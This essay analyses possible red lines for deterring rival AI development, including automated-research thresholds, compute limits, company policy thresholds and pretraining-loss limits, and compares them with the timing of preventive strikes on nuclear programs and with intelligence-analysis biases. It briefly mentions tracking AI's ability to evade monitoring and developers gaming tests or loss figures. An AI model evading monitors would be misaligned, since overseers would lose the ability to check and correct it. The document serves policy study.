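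*Superintelligence Strategy* does not define that point exactly, but its main candidate is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing this research. The paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities, but a recursion matters most, because it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. A country that had automated its research could expand the effort as fast as it could add computers.

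### Three tests for a red line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. (The other four concern whether the threat is believable and strong enough, and whether the rival responds to costs at all.)

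A line at full automation may not meet the first condition, because a rival might get most of the benefit while staying just short of full automation. If AI does a share *f* of the research work so quickly that only the human part takes time, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. If computer experiments also take a tenth of the original research time, and AI does a share *f* of the remaining work, research goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9(1 − *f*)) times as fast.

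| Share of the work that AI does | Speedup if only people take time | Speedup if experiments take time too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times |

Full automation is a dramatic step only in the middle column, which is unrealistic because laboratories need computers to run experiments. With a more realistic delay, a developer at 95% automation already has about two-thirds of its maximum speed without having crossed the line.

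Abecassis worries instead that the line comes very late. A government might tolerate AI that writes software by itself, and its rival might soon turn the same AI into a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A line so close to the outcome it is meant to prevent leaves little time to notice a violation and respond.

The second condition, monitoring, is even harder to meet. A foreign government would have to learn how people and machines divide the work inside a company, and a data center full of AI researchers may look much like one that serves customers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge. They answer that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to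 enforce a line if it needs those inspections to monitor it. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Even evaluators invited by a company can find evidence about its AI progress hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Although METR had access to internal data, it reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign intelligence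 service would probably have less evidence than METR did.

A line at full automation of AI research does better on the third condition. "No AI research without people" is about as short as "no gas", and both rules are at the end of a scale rather than in the middle. But the two sides may still disagree about what counts as full automation. If one employee reads the AI's plans every morning and approves them all, the research is arguably not fully automated, and a company could keep such an employee for that reason.

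### Does the line have to be precise?

About a week after the plan appeared, three analysts at the research organization RAND criticized it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that a government could tell when a rival's AI had reached the critical moment, and warned that this uncertainty could leave both sides on a hair trigger. Mazarr restates the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Waiting for certainty is no solution either, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block the attack.

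Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is specific enough to serve as a line. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation by itself. Abecassis had suggested that a recursion might end too quickly for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between its start and superintelligence.

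Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival has seemed eager to test it. Laws rely on words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example, but they think governments can start with a loose understanding and refine it in talks. If talks fail, the rival will learn from the first mild act of sabotage that it has gone too far.

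These comparisons are weaker than they look. A cyberattack that blacks out a city happens on a particular day and everyone notices it, so the only doubt is whether it was severe enough to cross the line. Courts settle what "reasonable" means, but no court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over automated research.

The bigger difficulty is that AI takes over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from the AI-assisted research of 2025, but assisted research becomes autonomous as AI takes on one task after another, and no single task obviously completes the change. A government can wait for full automation, which is a clear threshold in principle but may come too late, or it can act sooner and have to explain why it chose 80% automation rather than 70%.

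Whether a government needs an exact line depends on the response it is considering. It can step up spying, covert sabotage and export controls gradually as AI does a larger share of the research, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these measures don't need one. But the RAND analysts have the better argument on missile strikes, because a government would have to justify a strike to its own officials, its allies and a nuclear-armed target by citing a share of research work that no outsider can measure.

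### Training runs, chips and data centers

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the chips and computing power that advanced AI requires. Lawmakers and companies have proposed other measures.

| What the line limits | Who can see it | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Research done without people | Mainly the developer | Keep a few people to approve the AI's work |
| Computation used in training | The developer, and regulators if it reports honestly | Train more efficiently |
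| Chips and data centers | Rival states, at least in part | Hide the hardware or spread it out |
| Abilities that a company tests for | The company and any evaluators it invites | Change the tests or the policy |
| Skill at predicting text | The developer | Improve the model in a later stage of training |

Several governments have set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California used the same threshold in a law passed later that year. All of these thresholds are powers of ten, as were most of the answers when Schelling asked people to name a sum of money.

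A developer can estimate the number of operations a training run will use before it starts, so a line based on that number could give early warning. But the number becomes a worse guide to a model's ability each year as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 4 × 10²³ in five. Rival states would have to keep negotiating a lower line.

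*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reports a statement by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art. If McCandlish's figures cover all the training that California's law counts, most of the 2026 Claude models are below its threshold.

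Chips and data centers are the easiest of these for a rival to see. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure the hardware will stay this visible, since developers may learn to train models across many scattered sites or in hidden ones.

A chip count also shows only what a country could do with its chips. The same chips might answer customers' questions one month and run automated research the next. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal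 systems and data. The published figures would help a government interpret a chip count, if it trusted the company that published them.

A limit on chips or computing power is the easiest line to monitor. Abecassis admits that it would stop advanced AI from being developed at all and delay some of its benefits. It is therefore probably the hardest line to get a leading country to accept. Any particular number of chips would also be as arbitrary as a limit on enriched uranium.

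### A company announces that it has met its threshold

AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies. The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

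This is the closest thing so far to a public statement that a developer has crossed a line on the way to an intelligence recursion. But November 10 is the date of a filing, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's research changed in kind that week. METR had published its estimate of a doubled pace five days earlier, based on evidence its own staff found ambiguous. Anthropic could probably have justified making its announcement some months earlier or later. A rival government that treated the statement as a trigger for preventive action would be reacting to a company's forecast about itself.

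The company also controls the threshold. It has revised the policy at least four times since 2023 and has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it does not achieve this, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Such commercial interests might tempt a company to declare the threshold late, because declaring it invites regulation, or early, because investors may take it as good news. In this case, the company made the announcement earlier than it would have based on observed progress alone, because it also counted expected progress.

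### A limit on perplexity

Later that month, OpenAI suggested a measure that companies could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for tracking how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next word fragment in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

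Suppose a model reading a sentence gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three fragments that actually come next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by that, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model might give the same fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

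Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It is 1.39 for the first model in the example and 0.92 for the second. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on company code that it keeps out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between those points, and the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose only from 37% to 47%. Nothing on the scale marks the point where models begin to solve such problems.

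*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current loss would be reached in more than two years at the old rate, but in less than four months at the new one. A company or government that chose its limit based on the old trend would have had far less time to prepare than it expected.

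Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea and called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position. Their essay does not name anyone outside the companies who would check compliance.

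One advantage of perplexity is that it accounts for efficiency, since a model that predicts text better gets a better score however little computation it took. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

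Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning trains it to solve science problems and write code. Developers can also change the loss figure by changing how they arrange training or format the test. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

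Some of Kaplan's figures, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. They show how much a model's loss can leave out about its capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

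A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but rose from 130 to 140 on the index.

Kaplan's objection is convincing against using loss as the only limit. It is weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan would also track overall capability, AI's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But several measures may cross their limits at different times, and developers would then have to agree on which crossing counts.

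Rival governments would also have to rely on companies to publish the figures. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, so anyone judging Anthropic by its products would have underestimated the company.

Published losses also cannot show how far one country is ahead of another, and Delaney thinks this gap determines whether the country behind is in danger. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves are falling but cannot tell which company is ahead, or by how much.

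## How strikes on nuclear programs were timed

Governments have already had to decide when to attack a rival's dangerous technology. Several have bombed nuclear programs, and others have planned to. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. All but a handful took place during wars already under way. The peacetime attacks are more informative about timing because the attacker had to choose a date. A bomb program involves both dated events and gradual progress, so these cases give some evidence on whether attackers need a clear moment to act.

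### Reactors and centrifuges

A reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, but once a reactor has run for a while, its core holds radioactive material that bombing could spread over the surrounding area. The reactor's startup date therefore sets a clear deadline for an attacker who wants to avoid this contamination.

Uranium enrichment has no such date. Centrifuges enrich uranium gradually, and most of the work comes early. Enriching it to 5% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. Bombing a centrifuge hall may release toxic gas, but the danger stays about the same from month to month, so an attacker can always wait. Centrifuges also fit into tunnels, so a state can spread them out or bury them deeper as its program grows.

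### Osirak, 1981

Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor on Sunday, June 7, 1981. In its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), Israel told the UN Security Council that it had learned of two possible start-up dates for the reactor, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. Once the reactor was "hot", Israel said, bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, which no Israeli government could contemplate. Israel said it chose a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts on the site to have the day off, and that none of them was hurt. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

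The American ambassador in Tel Aviv gave a longer account in a secret cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981). Prime Minister Menachem Begin had been asking Washington since July 1980 to stop uranium shipments to Iraq. War broke out between Iraq and Iran that September, and the embassy suspected that Israel would use it as cover for an air strike. Iranian jets hit the site first, doing little damage but scaring off the French and Italian technicians for several months. Lewis believed that Israel had planned a strike and shelved it because work on the reactor had stopped. The technicians returned in early 1981, which renewed the threat that the reactor would start up.

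Begin said after the raid that Israel had decided to strike many months earlier but was delayed until waiting any longer would have meant missing the "propitious time". Lewis found the narrow window credible, since American intelligence also thought the reactor could start as soon as the remaining fuel arrived. But a deadline in July or September does not explain why Israel chose June 7. Lewis thought Begin might also have wanted to frighten Syria into removing some missiles, and did not rule out that the Israeli election at the end of the month was a factor. Begin's cabinet had also been divided. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, Defense Minister Ezer Weizman opposed an attack, and Begin took over the ministry after Weizman resigned.

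Milder measures had begun years earlier and did not depend on the start-up date. Ford, in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, describes about seven years of Israeli diplomacy, along with covert attacks that may have been Israel's work. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up reactor parts in a French port. In June 1980 a scientist working for Iraq was murdered in a Paris hotel, and two months later bombs exploded at an Italian supplier.

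Starting up the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb immediately. Even on Begin's premise, a weapon was one to three years away. The Independent (2021) reports that declassified American documents strongly suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions, and that the raid may have made Saddam Hussein try harder. The approaching start-up date forced Israel to act on a forecast it might have revised had it been able to wait.

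### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, before it had started up. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, when it said that the reactor had been close to completion. The main change in 2007 was in what Israel knew, since it obtained photographs from inside the building only that spring. Its leaders also worried that news of the discovery would leak and give Syria time to protect the site.

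Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused, and later wrote that destroying it would have been easy but that attacking a country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. The start-up date was therefore urgent for Israel but not for the United States, although both had seen much the same evidence.

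### Milestones that passed without an attack

The United States had an even clearer warning before China's first nuclear test. President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. The options included Taiwanese saboteurs and strikes on Chinese facilities with small nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested in helping. By late summer 1964, satellite photographs showed that a test site in western China was nearly ready. On September 15, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its bomb a month later. Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the expected military consequences of an attack.

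North Korea reached a similar point in the spring of 1994, when it removed about 8,000 used fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. William Perry, then the American defense secretary, later said the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". American planners thought they could destroy the reactor without spreading radiation, even though it had run for years, so starting up a reactor does not always rule out a strike. But they feared a strike would start a second Korean War. In June former President Carter went to Pyongyang and won a promise to freeze the program, and a formal agreement followed in October.

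Fuhrmann describes several other plans that came to nothing.

| State that considered a strike | Target | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | The crisis before the June 1967 war |
| Soviet Union | Chinese nuclear sites | The border crisis of 1969 |
| Soviet Union | A South African nuclear plant | Apparent preparations for a test in the 1970s |
| India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Several occasions between 1982 and 1987 |
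| Pakistan | Indian nuclear sites | The crisis of 1984 |

Only the South African plan started from a milestone. Three of the others arose from crises between the two countries. India repeatedly considered bombing Kahuta, where enrichment was growing gradually, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things. So a clear milestone is not enough to cause a strike, and a government can come close to striking without one.

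### The zone of immunity

Iran was a harder problem for Israel than Iraq or Syria because its program was mostly centrifuges. When American, British and Israeli intelligence services discovered the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, some Israeli officials wanted to bomb it at once, but Prime Minister Ariel Sharon did not authorize an attack. A decade later, Defense Minister Ehud Barak proposed a different kind of deadline, Iran's entry into a "immunity zone". Ronen Bergman's New York Times article *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012) explains that Iran would enter this zone once it had so much knowledge, equipment and material, in so many underground sites, that no attack could derail the program.

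Barak's deadline was the date on which Israel would lose the ability to prevent an Iranian bomb, rather than the date on which Iran could build one. It therefore depended on the attacker's weapons as much as on Iran's progress. Israel expected Iran to be safe from an Israeli attack in about nine months. The United States, which had heavier bombs, put its own limit at about fifteen months.

The two kinds of deadline diverged in August 2012, when Iran turned 38% of its more highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. The Jewish Press reported Barak as saying that this might delay the "moment of truth" by eight to ten months. The paper objected that Iran was still burying and dispersing its facilities, so the conversion had postponed a bomb but not immunity. If Barak had been following his own rule, the conversion should have made little difference to his deadline.

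Immunity is also a matter of degree. Each new tunnel makes an attack somewhat less effective, and Barak himself told the Davos forum that Iran was "drifting into" the zone, according to AIJAC's *Israel and the Iranian nuclear issue* (2012). Israeli experts disagreed about how much an attack could still achieve. The air force estimated that it would delay the program by three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a veteran of the intelligence service Mossad, thought the delay would be less than three months, in which case Iran was more or less immune already. Meir Dagan, who had recently retired as head of Mossad, called the idea of attacking "foolish".

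A government can also exaggerate such a deadline to get help. In 2009 an American official wrote that it was unclear whether the Israelis believed their own estimates or wanted to make Washington hurry. Bergman concluded that Israel would strike in 2012, but it did not. Foreign Policy's *What’s new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012) pointed to similar warnings in 2009 and 2010. More than thirteen years passed between Barak's warning and Israel's first large attack on the program.

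### Iran in June 2025

When Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years. Its stock had grown steadily, and Iran did not reach a new enrichment level that week. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough material for nine bombs, had recently taken new steps toward making a weapon, and might have one within a year or even a few months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb.

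Changes outside the nuclear program had made an attack much less risky for Israel than it would have been a year earlier. Israeli air raids in October 2024 had badly damaged Iran's air defenses. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was supposed to retaliate on Iran's behalf, had lost most of its leaders in a war with Israel that autumn, and Iran's ally in Syria had fallen in December.

Two events also came just before the attack. President Trump had given Iran sixty days to reach a deal, and Israel struck on the sixty-first. On June 12 the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors, for the first time in almost twenty years. The expired deadline and the board's finding may have helped to justify the attack or set its date, but Netanyahu later said that he had ordered preparations months earlier, in November 2024, and had first planned the attack for April.

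The United States joined nine days later and bombed three nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *Trump green‑lit Iran operation after Netanyahu urged joint assassination of Khamenei* (2026), Trump had begun to consider a strike that spring, when talks failed to produce a deal.

### The war that began on February 28, 2026

Eight months later the two countries attacked Iran again, with even less sign of a nuclear milestone. Iran had insisted in December that it was no longer enriching uranium anywhere, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his address on the first day, published in full by CTV News, Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could soon reach America. He called the threats imminent but named no particular step that Iran had taken or was about to take. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) records that General Dan Caine,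 the top American officer, described three military objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and its arms industry.

Reuters found that Trump had approved an operation against Iran before deciding when to carry it out. The capture of Venezuela's president in January, without any American deaths, and the mass protests in Iran later that month had made him more willing to attack. According to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026), the original plan was to strike in late March or early April. The United States and Israel also considered striking a week earlier than they did, but delayed, partly because of bad weather.

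On February 23 Netanyahu told Trump that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his top advisers in one place that Saturday. On Thursday Trump's envoys called from Geneva to say that talks with Iran were making no progress. Omani mediators described the talks as productive, and the two sides had already scheduled another round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump ordered the strikes on Friday, and the first bombs killed Khamenei on Saturday morning.

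Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the timing on March 2 by saying that Israel had been about to attack and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces. He also said the operation had to happen in any case. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) reports that Philip Klein, an editor at *National Review*, replied to Rubio's critics that they were confusing "Why?" with "Why now?" Administration officials admitted to congressional staff that they had no intelligence suggesting Iran would strike first. Naysan Rafati of the International Crisis Group told Fortune (2026) that opportunity had mattered at least as much as any threat.

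Netanyahu returned to Barak's argument when he told Fox News that Iran was building new bunkers that would make its missile and nuclear programs "immune within months", after which nobody could act. That may have been true, but Israeli leaders had said much the same in 2012, and outsiders can do little to check such a claim.

Iran's case suggests that states will attack a gradual program even if it crosses no clear threshold. Neither attack followed a new level of enrichment, and by 2026 Iran said it had stopped enriching altogether. Once the leaders had decided in principle to attack, they needed only an occasion, and a meeting in Tehran served as well as a nuclear milestone would have. The meeting may have served better, because the Iranians did not know it would prompt an attack.

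The idea of a zone of immunity helped the leaders reach that decision because they could use it to argue that waiting was dangerous even though no particular event was imminent. They could repeat the argument whenever Iran dug another tunnel, without committing themselves to act on any given day.

Still, the absence of a milestone may have contributed to the long delay before 2025. The 2015 nuclear agreement, American reluctance and fear of Hezbollah's rockets also contributed, and nobody can say how much each factor mattered. The 2026 war was not purely a strike on a nuclear program, since the attackers also wanted to destroy Iran's conventional forces and hoped to bring down its government.

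A gradual program also makes it hard to know when to stop attacking it. In May 2026, a month after the ceasefire, Netanyahu said the war was "not over" because Iran still had nuclear material that needed to be removed (Roy 2026, *Netanyahu says war with Iran isn’t over, need to secure uranium*).

### Which programs states attack, and when

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They compared these cases statistically with the far more common ones in which neither happened.

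Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states mostly attack nuclear programs they see as threatening. An attack is more likely if the two countries have a history of violent conflict or if the target has a highly authoritarian government. They estimated the coefficient for violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and another team has reproduced the figure from their data. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain.

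In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not generally deter attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the American decisions on China and North Korea, or with India's on Kahuta. The conclusion is probably partly right. States that feel threatened enough will risk serious consequences, but some consequences deter even them.

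These findings are more useful for identifying which programs are at risk than for predicting when an attack will come. Israel and Iraq had been enemies for more than thirty years by 1981, and Iraq had long been authoritarian, so neither fact explains why Israel struck that June.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in a nuclear program and another that watches without seeing exactly how far the program has come. Both the program's progress and the watching state's discovery of it depend partly on chance. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it notices too late and the other state gets its bomb. It may also attack by mistake because it believes the program is further along than it is.

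A simplified calculation shows why a government would wait. Suppose that an attack costs it 10 and a rival's bomb would cost it 100. Each month there is a 5% chance that the program collapses or a deal ends it, and a chance *q* that the rival finishes a bomb before anyone can react. Otherwise the government attacks a month later than it could have. Its expected loss from waiting is

100*q* + 10(1 − *q* − 0.05),

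which is less than 10 as long as *q* is below about 0.56%. If *q* rises slowly as the program advances, the government should wait, perhaps for years, and then attack when its estimate passes that level. But an analyst who puts *q* at 0.4% would advise waiting and one who puts it at 0.8% would advise war, and they could easily be reading the same reports.

Bas and Coe find that the progress of nuclear programs, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most of these confrontations went. The strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar fit their model fairly well if "imminent" means that a reactor is about to start rather than that a bomb is nearly finished. The 2026 attack on Iran fits badly, because the attackers emphasized that the program would soon be hard to destroy, and they struck when they had a chance to kill the country's leader.

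In the model, better monitoring can encourage a state to start a program, probably because a rival that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before striking. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage and missile defense as other policies that can backfire in the same way.

In a companion paper, Bas and Coe argue that deals to end a program tend to come either early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when both sides think it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat of immediate war makes it easier to enforce. The 1994 agreement with North Korea looks like a late deal. AI rivals might find a late deal harder to reach, since they may never agree that success is close.

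### How far the comparison goes

There are very few cases, and Israel took part in all four described here. It had an explicit policy, which Ford calls the Begin Doctrine, of not allowing a hostile neighbor to have a reactor that threatened Israel's survival. Other countries may need more of a trigger than Israel did, or may not attack at all. Fuhrmann and Kreps list more cases, but their list ends in 2000 and includes attacks made during wars.

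AI also lacks a good equivalent of the hot reactor. Bombing a data center is no more dangerous to people nearby after a model has finished training, though it achieves less because the developer may have copied the model elsewhere. A rival might therefore start to worry that the other side will become immune to attack, and hurry to act before it hardens its data centers or spreads its models among hidden ones.

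Most of the countries attacked were weak. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single important facility and could do little to retaliate. Iran had many sites, but by June 2025 it had lost much of its air defense and the help of its strongest ally in Lebanon. By contrast, American and Chinese AI developers use many data centers, and either government could retaliate heavily against an attack on them.

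None of the four strikes hit a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China, which already had nuclear weapons, in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War but missed. But no state has launched a preventive strike on the nuclear program of a rival whose arsenal could survive the attack and be used to retaliate. The United States and China both have such arsenals.

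## Why analysts miss gradual change

Before a government can consider attacking a rival, its analysts have to notice that the rival is becoming dangerous. Slow change is easy to miss, even when much of the evidence is public. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) offers an influential explanation. It collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, for which he searched laboratory research on perception for findings that would help them.

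### How a belief survives the evidence against it

In his chapter *Perception*, Heuer argues that people form a picture of a situation from very little information and then fit new information into it. It takes much more evidence to overturn the picture than it took to form it. If the evidence arrives in small pieces, each piece may be too weak to change the analyst's mind, and the analyst explains it away before the next arrives.

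Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a dangerous program. Ten reports then arrive, each 1.5 times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability from 5% to 75%. But an analyst who compares each report separately with the original 5% never gets above about 7%, and so dismisses all ten. (The example assumes that the reports are independent. Real reports often repeat the same source, in which case ten of them prove less.)

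Heuer quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who says this tendency is strongest when the information is ambiguous and when people are confident in their existing view and have committed themselves to it. Heuer thinks people mostly see what they expect to see, whether or not they like it, and he doubts that wishful thinking plays much of a part.

The daily routine of intelligence work makes gradual change even harder to notice. After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, American agencies reviewed their own performance and found that analysts had often hastily compared the day's reports with the previous day's, without studying the accumulated evidence. Officials also want an explanation within two or three days of an event, when little is known. Once an analyst has written one, both the analyst and the agency have a reason to defend it.

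### The experiments

Heuer's best-known illustration is a set of drawings that Gerald Fisher made in 1967, in which a man's face changes by tiny steps into a woman's figure. People who see only the middle drawing are equally likely to call it a man or a woman. People who see the whole series in order, from either end, keep seeing the image they started with well past the middle.

Some gradual series do not have this effect. When people view versions of the Mona Lisa whose mouth changes step by step from happy to sad, or from sad to happy, they tend to change their judgment of her expression early rather than late.

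*Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a 1964 study by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter. Bruner and Potter projected eight color slides and brought each slowly into focus over 13, 35 or 122 seconds, starting from one of three degrees of blur. They always stopped at the same point, short of full focus, and asked people what they saw. People who had started with a more blurred picture were less likely to recognize it, although everyone was looking at the same final image. According to Heuer, longer exposure to the blur also made recognition harder.

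Rohrlich and colleagues found much the same effect with 40 students and 30 line drawings. Students who saw a moderately blurred drawing without seeing an earlier version recognized it 55% of the time, and those who had first seen blurrier versions generally did worse. The effect persisted across gaps of up to 105 seconds filled with other pictures.

Rohrlich and colleagues disagree with Bruner and Potter about the cause. Bruner and Potter thought that people make a guess and keep it until something plainly contradicts it. If so, telling people that they are wrong should help, but in an earlier experiment it made no significant difference. In the new experiment, students recognized the next version of a picture 44% of the time after a wrong guess and 43% of the time after no guess. Rohrlich and colleagues conclude that people had put the parts of the picture together wrongly, for instance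 by seeing two suitcases as one camera. An analyst in a similar position might need to rearrange the evidence, and a warning that the old view was mistaken might not be enough.

In 2000 Daniel Simons and colleagues tested slow change directly by showing people photographs in which an object faded away or changed color over 12 seconds. Many people missed changes that would have been obvious if they had happened at once. In 2004 Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson rotated a scene one degree at a time, and people often came to accept a very different view as the original one. People who had missed the whole rotation reliably noticed when the experimenters then switched back to the original in a single step, because their memory of the scene had gradually changed along with it.

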